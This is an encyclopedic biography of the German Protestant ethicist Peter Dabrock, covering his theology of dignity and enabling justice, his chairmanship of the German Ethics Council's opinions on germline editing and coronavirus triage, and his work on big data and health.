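# Peter Dabrock: Protestant ethicist at Erlangen and former chair of the German Ethics Council

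## What training and posts led Peter Dabrock to the Erlangen chair of ethics?

Peter Dabrock, born on 24 July 1964, is a German Protestant theologian. Since 2010 he has held a chair of systematic theology, with ethics as its subject, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Bavaria. He is best known in Germany for his work on the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), the independent expert body that advises the government and parliament on subjects such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. He joined it in 2012 and chaired it from 2016 to 2020. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2016), the council's 26 members must represent theological concerns as well as scientific, medical, philosophical, social, economic and legal ones. Four of the members who met in April 2016 held doctorates in theology.

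Systematic theology is the branch of theology that sets out what a faith teaches and tests whether it holds up. German Protestant faculties count ethics as part of it. The University of Erlangen (FAU) directory of staff and institutes, which includes *Peter Dabrock*, lists a single institute of systematic theology with one chair for dogmatics, the study of doctrine, and another for ethics. This is partly because Protestantism has no central teaching office that could settle a moral question for its members, so anyone who wants to know what the faith implies for stem cells or organ donation has to reason from doctrine. In a similar spirit, Martin Hein, a Protestant bishop who sat on the council with Dabrock, told the Deutscher Ethikrat's readers when introducing himself that Protestants see conscience as the place where people reach ethical decisions.

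### Bochum

Public sources give few details of Dabrock's studies. FAU's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock*, a short biography on the university's website, lists nothing between his birth and his first professorship in 2002. The German National Library's catalogue lists a 1999 Bochum dissertation, which Dabrock published as *Antwortender Glaube und Vernunft* (2000), roughly "Answering Faith and Reason". IxTheo's *Dabrock, Peter 1964-*, an entry in a theological library index, gives his degree as Dr. theol. None of these sources records where he took his first degree, who supervised his doctorate, or whether he wrote a Habilitation, the second thesis that German professors traditionally needed.

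Dabrock's supervisor was probably Christofer Frey, though this is a guess. Frey, born in 1938, was professor of systematic theology with a focus on ethics at the Ruhr University Bochum, as IxTheo's *Frey, Christofer 1938-* confirms, and his name appears throughout the early pages of FAU's *Bibliographie Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock* (2024). In 1992 Frey, Dabrock and a colleague edited a revision course in dogmatics for students, with an appendix on ethics. It had reached its fifth edition by 1995, when they published a companion volume on ethics. For Frey's sixtieth birthday in 1998, Dabrock and Wolfgang Maaser edited a collection of Frey's studies in bioethics and wrote an opening essay on his "ethics of responsibility". A Festschrift, *Criteria of Justice*, followed in 2003.

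The joint work that best shows the influence is a short 2002 pamphlet on doing and refraining in clinical conflicts, such as when a doctor must decide whether stopping a treatment amounts to killing. Frey and Dabrock subtitled it "perspectives of a (not only) theological ethics of identity". They added "not only" because they meant the argument for a hospital ward, where many of the people deciding would not share their faith. In his thesis, Dabrock tries to explain how a theologian can talk in such a place without pretending to be something else.

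### Faith as an answer

Its field is fundamental theology, which asks how believers can explain what their faith is and why it should matter to outsiders. Catholics have long taught this as a separate discipline. Many Protestants distrust it because they suspect it of trying to prove the faith with neutral arguments first and adding God afterwards. The theologian Johannes Hoff (2002) explains in his review essay *Fundamentaltheologie im Gespräch* how Dabrock tries to avoid this problem. Dabrock starts the justification from within the faith and takes only the questions from outside. His theologian works between the church and the other disciplines and is accountable to both.

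For the philosophy behind this, he drew on another Bochum teacher, Bernhard Waldenfels, a social philosopher in the tradition of Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Emmanuel Levinas. As Hoff reconstructs the argument, every way of describing the world, whether in medicine, law or church teaching, brings some things into view by leaving others out. What people leave out comes back at the edge of their description as something foreign and makes a claim on them. They can answer the claim well or badly, but they can never put it fully into their own terms, so none of their rules is final. Following the Protestant theologians Karl Barth and Eberhard Jüngel, Dabrock goes beyond Waldenfels and reads this foreign claim (*Anspruch*) as an assurance (*Zuspruch*), a sign of God's nearness. On this account, faith is a reasoned answer to something believers did not make up themselves.

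Dabrock applied the idea to bioethics almost immediately. In 2004 he titled an essay on genetics and public health "One cannot not answer". Newborn screening, on which he had written the year before with two public health specialists, illustrates the phrase. Once a test can find a metabolic disorder in a baby a few days old, a health service that declines to offer the test has also made a choice, and parents can ask for its reasons.

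Hoff admired the book but thought it didn't adequately explain why the foreign should count as a *claim* rather than mere noise. If Dabrock argues from philosophy alone, he is supporting faith from outside, which he wanted to avoid, but if he relies on theology, he assumes what he needed to show. Hoff proposes a Catholic-leaning solution in which the church's tradition makes it possible to hear a claim without guaranteeing it. The problem gets harder when Dabrock turns to public ethics, because a geneticist can agree that embryo research raises hard questions and still deny that anyone is addressing her through them. Dabrock's answer, so far as he has one, is to make the public argument depend as little as possible on whether she hears such a claim.

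### Reasons that others can share

Dabrock argues that if every standpoint is particular, nobody can begin from universal principles. People can only start from where they are and keep extending their reasons beyond their own circle, testing at each step whether outsiders can follow. He calls this *Transpartikularisierung*. An essay of 2004 made it the task of theological bioethics and took its motto from the prophet Jeremiah, who told the exiles in Babylon to seek the good of the city they lived in. Tietz, in an essay on Dabrock's work, stresses that for him theological ethics engages with philosophy and culture from the start, not only once the theological work is finished.

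Dabrock worked longest on the case of human dignity. In 2001, during Germany's dispute over embryonic stem cells, he and Lars Klinnert published a pamphlet asking whether "orphaned" embryos, those left over with no prospect of a pregnancy, have dignity. In 2002 he called the concept's usefulness in bioethics "conditional", and two years later he called its use "problematic but necessary". His view is understandable, since a Christian can ground dignity in God's address to each human being, while a secular lawyer can ground it in the first article of the German constitution. They can agree on many questions for different reasons, but those reasons begin to lead to different answers when the question is about an embryo of eight cells.

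By 2010 he had a historical argument for why the translation works. *First Things First* (2010), one of several replies to an essay of his in the journal *Christian Bioethics*, summarizes his argument that Christian roots have shaped the outlook of western Europeans, so that believers and secular thinkers both treat human dignity as a central moral category. If that is right, a theologian who speaks of dignity in parliament reminds people of a view they already partly hold. It also makes the method rather European, and it is less clear what he would say to an audience without that history. *The Indispensability of Theological Adscription in Biomedicine* (2010), a Lutheran reply, endorses his theological starting point, God's address to the human being, but finds that he had not developed it far enough.

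In 2003 Dabrock wrote about *Körperwelten*, the touring exhibition of preserved human corpses, under a title that translates as "Not forbidding something does not necessarily mean approving of it". He defended the distinction between what the law should permit and what ethics can endorse, which lets a religious ethicist object to a practice without asking the state to ban it.

### Marburg and the rationing of health care

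In 2002 the Philipps University of Marburg made Dabrock junior professor of bioethics. Germany had just introduced junior professorships as a route to a full chair without the Habilitation, which may explain why no record of one turns up for him. He held the post until 2008 and was then professor of social ethics at Marburg until 2010. During his Marburg years he edited a volume on therapeutic cloning with Jens Ried, wrote on genetics with public health researchers, and in 2004 joined five co-authors from several disciplines to ask in the German medical weekly *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* whether obesity is a disease. The question is partly about money, because patients have a claim on their insurer if a condition counts as a disease but may not if it counts as a personal failing.

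Dabrock had been thinking about such claims since the late 1990s. In 1999 he published a critique of the philosopher Otfried Höffe, who wanted to understand justice in health care as fair exchange. That model works well for a worker who pays premiums at thirty and draws on them at seventy, but poorly for a child born severely ill, who has put nothing in and perhaps never will. Dabrock later proposed a different measure, enabling justice (*Befähigungsgerechtigkeit*), by which a just society puts people in a position to take part in its life. The theologian Torsten Meireis, in *Befähigungsgerechtigkeit und Bildung*, notes that by Dabrock's own account he coined the term in 2001, and that he built it on the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

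Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach holds that justice concerns what people are actually able to do and be. Equal shares don't secure this, because if two people receive the same sum and one needs a wheelchair, their abilities to get to work will still be very different. Dabrock's "take part" also draws partly on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw modern society as made up of separate systems such as the economy, law, education and medicine. In a 2006 essay, Dabrock looked for an account of inclusion and social justice between Luhmann and the political philosopher John Rawls. Because illness can shut a person out of several of Luhmann's systems at once, health care has special weight among the goods a state distributes.

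The 2001 article applied the measure to setting priorities in health care and combined enabling justice with the idea of a "decent minimum", a level of care that everyone can count on. On this view, a public insurer that cannot pay for everything should first identify the treatments people need to take part in society at all, and guarantee those regardless of how much the patient has paid in. It can ration only care above that minimum. People disadvantaged by disability or poverty may need more than an equal share to reach it.

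An age limit is a harder test, and Dabrock returned to it several times between a workshop in 2001 and an article in 2006. There is a reasonable case that a rule withholding, say, dialysis after eighty treats people alike over a whole life, since everybody who lives long enough grows old, and it frees money for patients who have had fewer years. Enabling justice weighs against such a limit, because age is a crude measure of what a treatment would let someone do. A new hip at eighty-two may keep a widow in her choir and out of a nursing home. But the criterion does not specify how much participation is enough, and a patient who will never again take part in much could fare badly under it. In *Befähigungsgerechtigkeit*, a book of nearly 400 pages written with the assistance of Ruth Denkhaus, Dabrock (2012) brought the theory together. A later reference text, *Gerechtigkeit (ethisch)* (Dabrock,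 2025), covers justice as an ethical concept.

### The living body

Part of the reply to that worry is his concept of a person. German has two words for the body. *Körper* is the body that a surgeon operates on or a scanner measures, while *Leib* is the body as someone lives in it, feels with it and meets others through it. Theologians and philosophers call the second aspect *Leiblichkeit*, which FAU translates as "bodiliness" and lists among his main research fields. The distinction comes from Waldenfels's philosophical tradition, above all from Merleau-Ponty.

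Dabrock's approach is clearest in the case of dementia. In February 2007, while Germany was debating advance directives, he wrote in the newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* that people with dementia and mental disabilities can also express their will to live, and that the rest of us have to listen and look closely. A woman might sign a paper at sixty refusing treatment if she ever lost her mind. At seventy-eight she no longer knows her children, but she hums and reaches for her food. Then she gets pneumonia. Someone who equates self-determination with the signed paper will let her die, while someone who takes the living body seriously has to count her humming as an expression of will too. Counting it makes the doctor's decision harder and gives relatives a good deal of room to see what they wish to see, but it still treats the woman as a participant.

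He had applied the same perspective to the beginning of life in 2004, in an essay on therapeutic cloning and the genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Arguments about embryos usually depend on which properties a cluster of cells has on a given day. In a living-body approach, the embryo's relation to the woman who would carry it also matters, and an embryo in a laboratory dish lacks that relation.

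### Erlangen, the doctors and the church

Dabrock moved to Erlangen in October 2010, according to FAU's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock elected chairperson of the German Ethics Council* (2016). FAU describes the chair's profile as "foundational-theological and concrete ethics", which fits his thesis on Waldenfels and his later years of work on health insurance. It also counts advice to decision-makers as part of the discipline. In 2015 he declined a chair at the Humboldt University of Berlin. From 2022 to 2024 he was spokesperson of the theology department and vice dean of the philosophical faculty to which it belongs. The university awarded him its Medal of Merit in 2023, and its research centre EmpkinS praised his media work as well as his research in *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock has earned the Medal of Merit*. FAU's biography, which includes publications into 2026, still gives the Erlangen chair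 as his post and lists no later one.

Dabrock gained his early experience as an adviser at the German Medical Association, the national body of the medical profession, where he sat on the Central Ethics Committee from 2004 to 2013. He joined the committee two years into his junior professorship at Marburg. His 2012 paper, again in *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, deals with medical treatment of people who are not ill, mainly cosmetic surgery. In 2011 he also joined the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission.

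The Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria ordained Dabrock as an honorary pastor in 2011, when he already held the chair and had been a professional ethicist for years. In the same year the council of the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the federation of the country's main Protestant regional churches, issued a memorandum on health policy that FAU lists among his works. Its title, "And our sick neighbour too!", is the last line of a well-known German evening hymn. He belonged to the EKD's Chamber for Public Responsibility from 2014 to 2021 and has sat on the steering board of the network of such chambers since 2022.

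The EKD stopped a text on sexual ethics that Dabrock had worked on, and in 2015 he and four co-authors published it themselves as *Unverschämt – schön*. The university's pages give no reason for the church's decision. The title puns on the German for "outrageously beautiful" and "beautiful without shame", and the subtitle promises a sexual ethics that is "Protestant and true to life". One of the four was Stefanie Schardien, his co-author on the 2004 book about human dignity. In 2016 Dabrock argued in the Protestant monthly *Zeitzeichen* that freedom distinguishes a Protestant sexual ethics from official Catholic teaching, and called it the core of the brand.

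## What did he do on the German Ethics Council?

Germany's government set up a National Ethics Council in 2001. Parliament gave its successor, the German Ethics Council, a legal basis in the Ethics Council Act of July 2007, and the new council started work the following April. Its 26 members serve four-year terms. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Peter Dabrock neuer Vorsitzender des Deutschen Ethikrates* (2016), the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, appoints half of them on parliament's proposal and half on the government's. They can serve at most two terms, and members of a parliament or government may not join. Parliament and the government can ask the council for advice, and it can also choose its own subjects.

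Most of this work ends in an opinion, a published report with non-binding recommendations. Members who disagree with the majority can say so in it. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2016* (2017) gives an example involving couples who want to carry and raise an embryo left over from another couple's fertility treatment. Most members thought such couples should be married or in a legal partnership. A minority saw no need for a legal tie, while some would have accepted only married couples.

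### Deputy, then chair

Norbert Lammert, then president of the Bundestag, appointed Dabrock in April 2012. When the Deutscher Ethikrat (2012) introduced its new members, Dabrock chose the verse from Jeremiah he had used as the motto of his 2004 essay. He called Babylon a mirror image of modern society and warned believers against self-righteously turning away from it.

The German Ethics Council (2012) announced that its members had elected the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen as chair and Dabrock as one of her three deputies on 26 April. The chair and deputies form the board, so FAU's biography lists him as a board member from 2012 to 2020, covering both this post and his later one as chair. That August he presented a paper to the full council on the circumcision of boys for religious reasons. A court in Cologne had recently treated the practice as bodily harm, and Jewish and Muslim families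 did not know whether they were breaking the law.

The council elected him chair on 28 April 2016. His deputies were the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts, the psychologist Andreas Kruse and the medical ethicist Claudia Wiesemann. The lawyer Volker Lipp replaced Kruse in May 2018. Dabrock's second term ended in April 2020, and the law did not allow him a third. In May the new council chose the medical ethicist Alena Buyx to succeed him.

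As chair, Dabrock coordinated the council's work and represented it in public, but he could not issue an opinion on his own or keep a minority view out of one. He told FAU in 2016 that he saw himself as a mediator between disciplines and opinions, who had to protect the variety of views and still get the members to develop shared standards. In his first months he and his deputies met four federal ministers and the leaders of three parliamentary groups. Working groups draft the council's opinions, and the full council debates them. Buyx, not Dabrock, led the group behind the best-known opinion of his chairmanship, on the human germline. Her group met 30 times, and 18 of the council's 26 members took part.

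The chair has a public platform because he opens the press conference and journalists ask him for interviews afterwards. In those interviews, it can be hard to tell whether he is speaking as chair or as a theologian.

### Changing the human germline

The germline consists of eggs and sperm, the cells they come from, and the cells of the early embryo. A genetic change in these cells can pass to all later generations. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids making such changes for the purpose of reproduction. Parliament passed it long before CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made them look feasible.

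Dabrock (2019) told reporters how the council had come to work on human germline editing in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Eingriffe in die menschliche Keimbahn“*. In 2015 Chinese scientists tried germline editing on human embryos that could not have survived. The worldwide consensus afterwards was that nobody should edit the germline until the risks were manageable and society broadly agreed. By 2017 the American science academies no longer required broad agreement, only that scientists take public opinion into account. Dabrock thought this reduced the public to spectators. In September 2017 the council urged Germany's government and parliament to get involved, and the acting minister Hermann Gröhe asked the council to help them do so.

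The working group had been meeting for almost a year when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced, on 26 November 2018, the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. The same day, in *Application of germline editing currently not ethically justifiable* (2018), the German Ethics Council called this a serious violation of ethical obligations. Dabrock went further at the press conference, saying that human beings now existed as genetically modified organisms and that 26 November might one day join 14 July and 9/11 among the dates that everyone recognises.

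In *Intervening in the Human Germline* (2019), the German Ethics Council unanimously concluded that the old categorical rejection of germline interventions could not be upheld. The members reasoned that dignity and the right to life belong to actual or at least potential persons, and that a germline is neither. They added that the germline changes all the time through natural processes and human behaviour. They also unanimously opposed using the technique on patients for now, because the tool can cut DNA in the wrong place and, in an embryo, may reach some cells and miss others. They called for an international moratorium on clinical use, with regular reviews, and for an international agency to set standards. They wanted research without human embryos to continue.

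The council used invented cases for much of its reasoning and assumed in them that the technique had become safe. In one, both parents have cystic fibrosis, a severe inherited disease. Doctors can often help couples at risk by testing embryos and implanting a healthy one, but all of this couple's embryos would have the disease. The council found no categorical reason to forbid them a germline intervention. One council member, Stephan Kruip, chaired the German cystic fibrosis association.

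In the next, harder case, a woman carries a mutation that gives her a 75 percent lifetime risk of breast cancer, compared with about 12 percent for women in general, and each of her children has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. An intervention would reduce the child's risk rather than prevent a disease that was certain to occur, and the council left the case undecided. It thought the argument for intervening was weaker still for a couple who want to change eleven gene sites to protect a child from late-onset Alzheimer's, because many other factors contribute to the disease. On enhancement, such as altering a gene to improve athletic performance, many members thought a blanket answer was inappropriate.

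A few members rejected germline editing altogether. They argued that it cures no one, because the patient does not exist yet. In their view, it serves the parents' wish for a genetically related child, and parents can adopt or use donated sperm. The philosopher Tina Rulli makes a similar point in an analogy that appears in the *Tag Archives* of Science Surf, a personal science blog. She says that a man who can decline a pill that would make him sick does not urgently need the antidote. A large majority of the council disagreed and considered a couple's chance of having a healthy child a legitimate goal for research.

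They split again over research that destroys embryos. Most members would permit it, usually with embryos left over from fertility treatment, though some would let scientists create embryos for the purpose. One member would accept it only as a last resort. Others rejected it altogether but disagreed about whether it was right for Germans to use findings from such research abroad. Lob-Hüdepohl (2019), a Catholic theologian and deputy leader of the working group, told reporters that members had not wanted to get stuck in such controversies.

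### What Dabrock said for himself

The council did not attach names to these positions, so Dabrock's own views have to come from other sources. In a 2018 book with Matthias Braun and Hannah Schickl, he distinguished objections that would rule out even the research, such as those based on human dignity or naturalness, from objections only to using the technique. Safety is an objection of the second kind, since better technology could remove it. The three also noted growing criticism of the idea that an embryo deserves absolute protection because of what it could become. Scientists can now reprogram ordinary adult cells, so an embryo's potential may no longer be unique. A genetic epidemiologist replies on Science Surf that one could just as well extend protection to the reprogrammed cells, and that a stem cell lacks a mother's support. Dabrock would find it hard to dispute the last point, because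 he puts so much weight on the embryo's relation to the woman who carries it.

In October 2019 a health magazine asked him whether germline editing might be acceptable one day. He answered that if it became safe enough, it would even be required (*geboten*) for severe diseases where it could spare people grave limitations and an early death. He added that most of the council held this view.

That overstates the opinion. The vast majority did say yes to preventing hereditary disorders, but the council concluded that such interventions would be permissible in principle. It said only "some" saw a duty to permit them, which is still weaker than a duty to carry them out. For parents, the difference is between having a choice and being obliged to have their child's genome edited.

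A blogger at Science Surf attacked the interview the next day and reasonably asked whether Dabrock was speaking for the council, the Protestant church, theology or himself. The blogger also caught a factual mistake. Dabrock had said that He's edit might shorten the twins' lives by ten years, but the study behind that worry had been withdrawn by its authors three weeks earlier. Other parts of the attack are less convincing. The blogger objects to Dabrock's claim that nobody knows the side effects, saying they are known and catastrophic, but that hardly weakens the case for a moratorium. Dabrock does not appear to have replied.

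René Röspel, who handled the subject for the Social Democrats in parliament, also criticised the opinion on the day of publication, saying that the council had left decisive questions open (Röspel 2019, *Deutscher Ethikrat für Moratorium bei Keimbahneingriffen an Menschen*). Dabrock answered this sort of complaint at the press conference. He said that a plain yes or no was too simple for a global debate, and that a bare call for a moratorium would have been moralising rather than ethics. This reply works better for the public than for a legislator, who must eventually decide what a laboratory may do with a leftover embryo. Still, Röspel could learn from the opinion exactly which premises he would have to accept to reach a yes or a no.

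In 2020 the German Ethics Council issued a joint statement on genome editing with its French and British counterparts, according to the news service idw. Dabrock and two co-authors also published a letter in *Nature* on the ethics of genome editing.

### The coronavirus recommendation

By late March 2020, Germany had closed its schools and most of its shops, and doctors feared they would run out of ventilators. On 27 March, two weeks before Dabrock's term ended, the council responded with a short "ad hoc recommendation", *Solidarity and Responsibility during the Coronavirus Crisis* (2020), which recorded no dissent. It addressed who should get treatment when there is not enough for everyone, and how a country should decide when to end a lockdown.

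The council's answer to the first question starts from the constitution. The state may not rank human lives, whether by age, social role or life expectancy, even if a ranking would save more people. It can therefore tell hospitals what they must not do, but little about what they should do. The council left that guidance to the medical associations, and wanted uniform rules so that a patient's chances would not depend on which doctor treated them.

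The council then distinguished two situations. In the first, two patients arrive and only one ventilator is free. The doctor has to choose, and the death of the patient who goes without is attributed to the disease rather than the doctor, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In the second, a patient is already on the ventilator and still needs it to survive when another patient with better prospects arrives. The council said that taking the machine away would be unlawful, though a doctor who did so conscientiously and by transparent criteria could expect leniency from the courts.

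The council promised understanding to anyone who committed the act but still forbade it, because it feared that a law permitting the act would do more lasting damage than a number of tragic decisions. It also had confidence in the medical associations, but in December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament itself had to protect disabled people from discrimination in such decisions.

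The members supported the lockdown restrictions for the time being, but insisted that protecting life does not automatically override every other right and that everyone has to accept some general risk. They listed people the restrictions could harm, including patients with postponed treatments, nursing home residents without visitors, and women and children at risk of violence at home. They said the government would have to start lifting restrictions if each infected person passed the virus on to fewer than one other person over a sustained period. The strategy would lose its legitimacy, they said, if it failed to relieve the hospitals within a set time or did more damage than it prevented.

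The council wanted politicians to explain all this early, because people put up with restrictions more readily if they can see an end to them. It said scientists could advise on the decisions but should not make them. It ended by calling the crisis the moment of "democratically legitimised politics", rejecting the common saying that a crisis is the hour of the executive.

### Organ donation and the end of life

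Dabrock took firmer positions in his own name. In 2018 the health minister Jens Spahn proposed an opt-out system for organ donation, under which every adult would count as a donor unless they had objected. The council held a public evening on the arguments for and against. Dabrock opposed the proposal in a magazine for people learning German, under a headline that translates as "Silence is not consent", and in the title of a 2019 article he called it "unnecessary and harmful".

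A good reply to the slogan is that surveys regularly find most Germans approve of organ donation, so people who say nothing are probably more often willing than unwilling, and people on the waiting list die in the meantime. But if the body is the person's way of being in the world, as Dabrock holds, then a guess based on what most people want is a poor substitute for asking the individual. The Bundestag rejected Spahn's proposal in January 2020.

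Less is on record about his view of brain death. During his first term, the council debated whether brain death is the death of the human being, and its members were divided. In 2012 he had co-written an essay on "grey zones between life and death" with a plea for more honesty, and in 2015 he was one of ten authors of an article on how to determine death. The titles show that he was interested in the question, but not which side he took.

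Dabrock opposes the normalisation of assisted suicide. In 2015, when parliament was debating a ban on organised assistance, he published an article titled "My end does not belong only to me", arguing in its subtitle that society must prevent suicide from becoming a normal end to life. That year he also wrote, with two co-authors, about "the power of normalisation". The worry is that once assistance becomes an ordinary service, a frail man who sees the burden his care places on his daughter may feel that he needs a reason to stay alive. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban and recognised a right to a self-determined death. Dabrock then disputed the court's conclusions in *Zeitzeichen*, arguing that Protestants should interpret self-determination, the court's central term, with an eye to protecting life.

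### After the council

After he left office, he continued to comment on the pandemic in newspapers and magazines. The recommendation he had signed in 2020 mentioned schools in a single sentence, but in 2021 he wrote in *Philosophie Magazin* that pandemic policy was failing children and adolescents "disastrously", although their welfare had special ethical and constitutional weight.

The council had already published an opinion on whether vaccination should be compulsory during Dabrock's last full year as chair (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Infobrief*, 2019). In November 2021, as hospitals filled up again, Frank Ulrich Montgomery, the chair of the World Medical Association, complained on television of a "tyranny of the unvaccinated". Many people found the phrase offensive. Dabrock defended it in an article whose title calls it exaggerated "but ethically right". That winter he also supported compulsory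 vaccination, which parliament voted down in April 2022.

Dabrock would not let the state presume consent to organ donation after death, but he would let it require vaccination. The usual way to reconcile these positions is to argue that an unvaccinated person can infect others and may take up a hospital bed that someone else needs, whereas a person who declines to donate organs only fails to help. That difference mattered less as it became clear that vaccinated people could also pass on the virus, and the case for compulsion came to rest mainly on the need to keep hospital beds free.

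## How did a bioethicist come to work on data and digital technology?

Dabrock came to work on data through biobanks, which store blood, tissue or DNA together with information about the donors. Researchers may go back to the same sample for decades. In May 2011 he submitted a statement on biobanks to a hearing in the German parliament. FAU lists several of his works on the subject from 2011 to 2013, including a co-edited book on trust in biobanking and a co-written 115-page study, *Beyond Genetic Privacy*.

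Biobanks raise most of the problems Dabrock later met in big data. Suppose a man gives blood for a diabetes study in 2011. Ten years later, researchers want to search the same sample for genes linked to dementia, which nobody mentioned when he signed the consent form. His genome also reveals something about his sister, who never gave consent. Removing his name from the sample offers limited protection, because almost nobody else has the same genome. In one essay from these years, Dabrock asked which duty comes first, respecting a person's autonomy or serving the common welfare. In another, he and two colleagues discussed consent alongside a possible duty to take part in research. Such a duty is at least plausible in a public health system, since every patient benefits from what doctors learned from earlier ones.

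### Brussels

Dabrock was a member of the European Group on Ethics from 2011 to 2016. In 2012 the group issued Opinion 26, on the ethics of information and communication technologies, which FAU lists among the official statements he took part in. According to the European Commission's *Ethical aspects of information and communication technologies* (2012), the group held a public round table before finishing the text, to gather evidence and views from outsiders.

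*Governance of ICT Security* (2013), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described Opinion 26 as the group's first analysis of these technologies. It was the first to cover the field as a whole, but the group had already published opinions on health care in the information society in 1999 and on electronic implants in 2005. Its members, like Dabrock, had come to computing through medical ethics.

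The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies issued two more opinions on related subjects while he was a member. *Ethics of Security and Surveillance Technologies* (2014) appeared about a year after Edward Snowden revealed how much of the world's communications American and British agencies were collecting. The second opinion, in October 2015, covered new health technologies and citizens' role in them.

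### Big data and providence

In November 2014 Dabrock published an essay in *Zeitzeichen* titled "Secrecy, Freedom, Forgiveness", with a subtitle on why big data recalls the doctrine of providence. Providence is the Christian teaching that God knows, sustains and guides everything that happens. In Psalm 139, God knows what the speaker will say before he says it. An internet company with records of someone's searches, purchases and movements can also guess what she will do next and try to influence it with an offer.

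Each of the three words in the title marks a point where the comparison with God is uncomfortable for the company. Believers have no secrets from God, but they can still keep secrets from their neighbours, and God does not sell what he knows. Theologians have long argued over whether people can act freely if God foresees what they do, and a common answer is that foreseeing an act does not cause it. A company that predicts behaviour in order to change it cannot give that answer. In Christian teaching, the God who knows every sin can also forgive it, whereas a lender who finds a missed payment from nine years ago has little reason to. Forgiveness is probably the most useful of the three ideas, because people sometimes need to start again, and that is a reason for deleting data that privacy alone does not provide.

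The analogy between big data and providence has limits. Companies know far less than God is supposed to. They group a customer with people who clicked as she did and are often wrong about her, so calling them omniscient takes their advertising rather too seriously. Providence also includes care for the person, which nobody expects from an advertising network. A defender could reply that the analogy is meant to show big data as providence without the goodness.

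Dabrock returned to the theme in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on Christmas Eve 2018, again under Jeremiah's line about seeking the good of the city. The subtitle describes people under constant surveillance, broken down into data points that platform companies reassemble into forecasts of behaviour and use for advertising. He asked what to do if human dignity risked being "granularised". His worry fits his older distinction between the two German words for the body. A tracker measures a *Körper*, and a company that has only the measurements may treat them as the whole person.

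### A runner and her wristband

The German Ethics Council began its work on big data and health in 2015, a year before Dabrock became chair. The work took two and a half years and ended on 30 November 2017 with a 307-page opinion (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Ethikrat fordert eine an Datensouveränität orientierte Gestaltung von Big Data im Gesundheitsbereich*, 2017). Council member Augsberg told reporters that big data already shaped everyday life, often without anyone noticing (*Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Big Data und Gesundheit“*, 2017).

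An invented case illustrates the council's argument. A woman buys a fitness tracker to train for a half marathon. It records her steps, pulse, sleep and routes, and she agrees to let the manufacturer store this data to draw up a training plan. Four years later, a university hospital wants to find out whether changes in pulse at night give early warning of a heart rhythm disorder, and it asks the manufacturer for the data of 200,000 customers.

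Three principles of traditional data protection law restrict this kind of reuse. Under purpose limitation, whoever holds data may use them only for the purpose stated at the start, which in her case was a training plan. Data minimisation means collecting as little as possible, so a manufacturer that followed it strictly might never have kept her pulse at night. Consent requires her to know what she is agreeing to, but nobody had designed the heart study when she bought the wristband. German law lets researchers process personal data without consent in some cases, if the research cannot do without them and a careful weighing of interests favours it. In *Big Data and Health* (2017), the German Ethics Council concluded that the principles themselves could hardly be reconciled with big data, because its value comes from combining data collected for other reasons. The Council did not want to ban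 such uses or accept weaker protection.

They also thought the law was wrong to sort data into sensitive and harmless kinds in advance. Step counts and shopping habits look harmless until someone uses them to predict heart disease, so protection has to depend on how people use the data, which may change. Removing the runner's name would not protect her enough, since her route begins at her front door every morning. Her right to have data corrected or deleted is of little use if she cannot find out who has them. The council welcomed parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect, but did not think it solved these problems.

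### Data sovereignty

The council's alternative was data sovereignty, which it defined as the responsible shaping of informational freedom. The idea builds on informational self-determination, which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised as a right in a 1983 case about the national census. The council added that people should still be able to intervene in the flow of their data after handing it over. To be responsible, they must also consider what solidarity and justice require.

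The members knew that "sovereignty" was a strange word for this, and noted that it once described God or an absolute ruler, who could do anything without regard to other powers. They preferred to describe the sovereign person as someone who has a body, lives among others and depends on both. This is close to Dabrock's own view of the person, and the opinion also discusses social justice in terms of the capability approach, although neither passage is attributed to him.

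Two of the recommendations would matter most to the runner. One is "data donation", which would let her release her data for medical research without tying them to a particular study, after a full explanation of the consequences, including those for her relatives. The other is a "data agent", software that manages her data according to her wishes. For example, she might let university hospitals use her pulse data, refuse insurers, and ask to be consulted before anyone combines the pulse data with genetic data. She could change her mind later, and with some exceptions, any system that took in her data would have to be able to delete them.

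The council wanted doctors and researchers to keep asking for consent, but to offer more ways of giving it. People could decide once, at intervals or case by case, or leave the decision to an independent trustee. Dabrock had also defended asking for consent as the default for organ donation. But the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will let approved researchers use health records unless the patient objects.

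The council also recommended that public authorities build the computing infrastructure for hospitals and basic research, so that these do not depend on commercial providers outside European data protection rules. Apps should protect privacy by default, and providers should explain in plain terms what data go into an algorithm and what it infers from them. Medical products that use big data should pass the usual clinical tests. The council preferred voluntary codes and certificates, as long as they worked, to detailed laws, but said the state would have to intervene if companies did not give people the tools to control their data.

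In April 2020 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, tried something close to data donation. It asked people to share pulse and sleep data from their trackers to help it look for signs of fever across the country. Around half a million people shared their data.

The council's scheme has two practical difficulties. If the hospital has already used the runner's pulse to train a statistical model, deleting her record does not change the model. The council's members also observed that people often accept default settings because they lack time or understanding. Most would presumably do the same with a data agent, so whoever wrote its defaults would be deciding for them.

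### The insurer's discount

Suppose the runner's health insurer now offers her a lower premium for sharing her step count. She runs four times a week, so she benefits. A colleague with a bad knee pays more, and so does one who is fit but doesn't want to wear a tracker.

The council thought that such premiums undermine statutory health insurance, which protects people against illness largely without regard to how they live. In private insurance, where premiums reflect risk, people who keep their data to themselves could pay more for exercising a basic right. Dabrock had made a related argument in 1999 against Höffe's idea of health care as fair exchange. The more an insurer knows about its customers, the more easily it can charge each of them according to their likely costs, and the worse off people born ill are likely to be.

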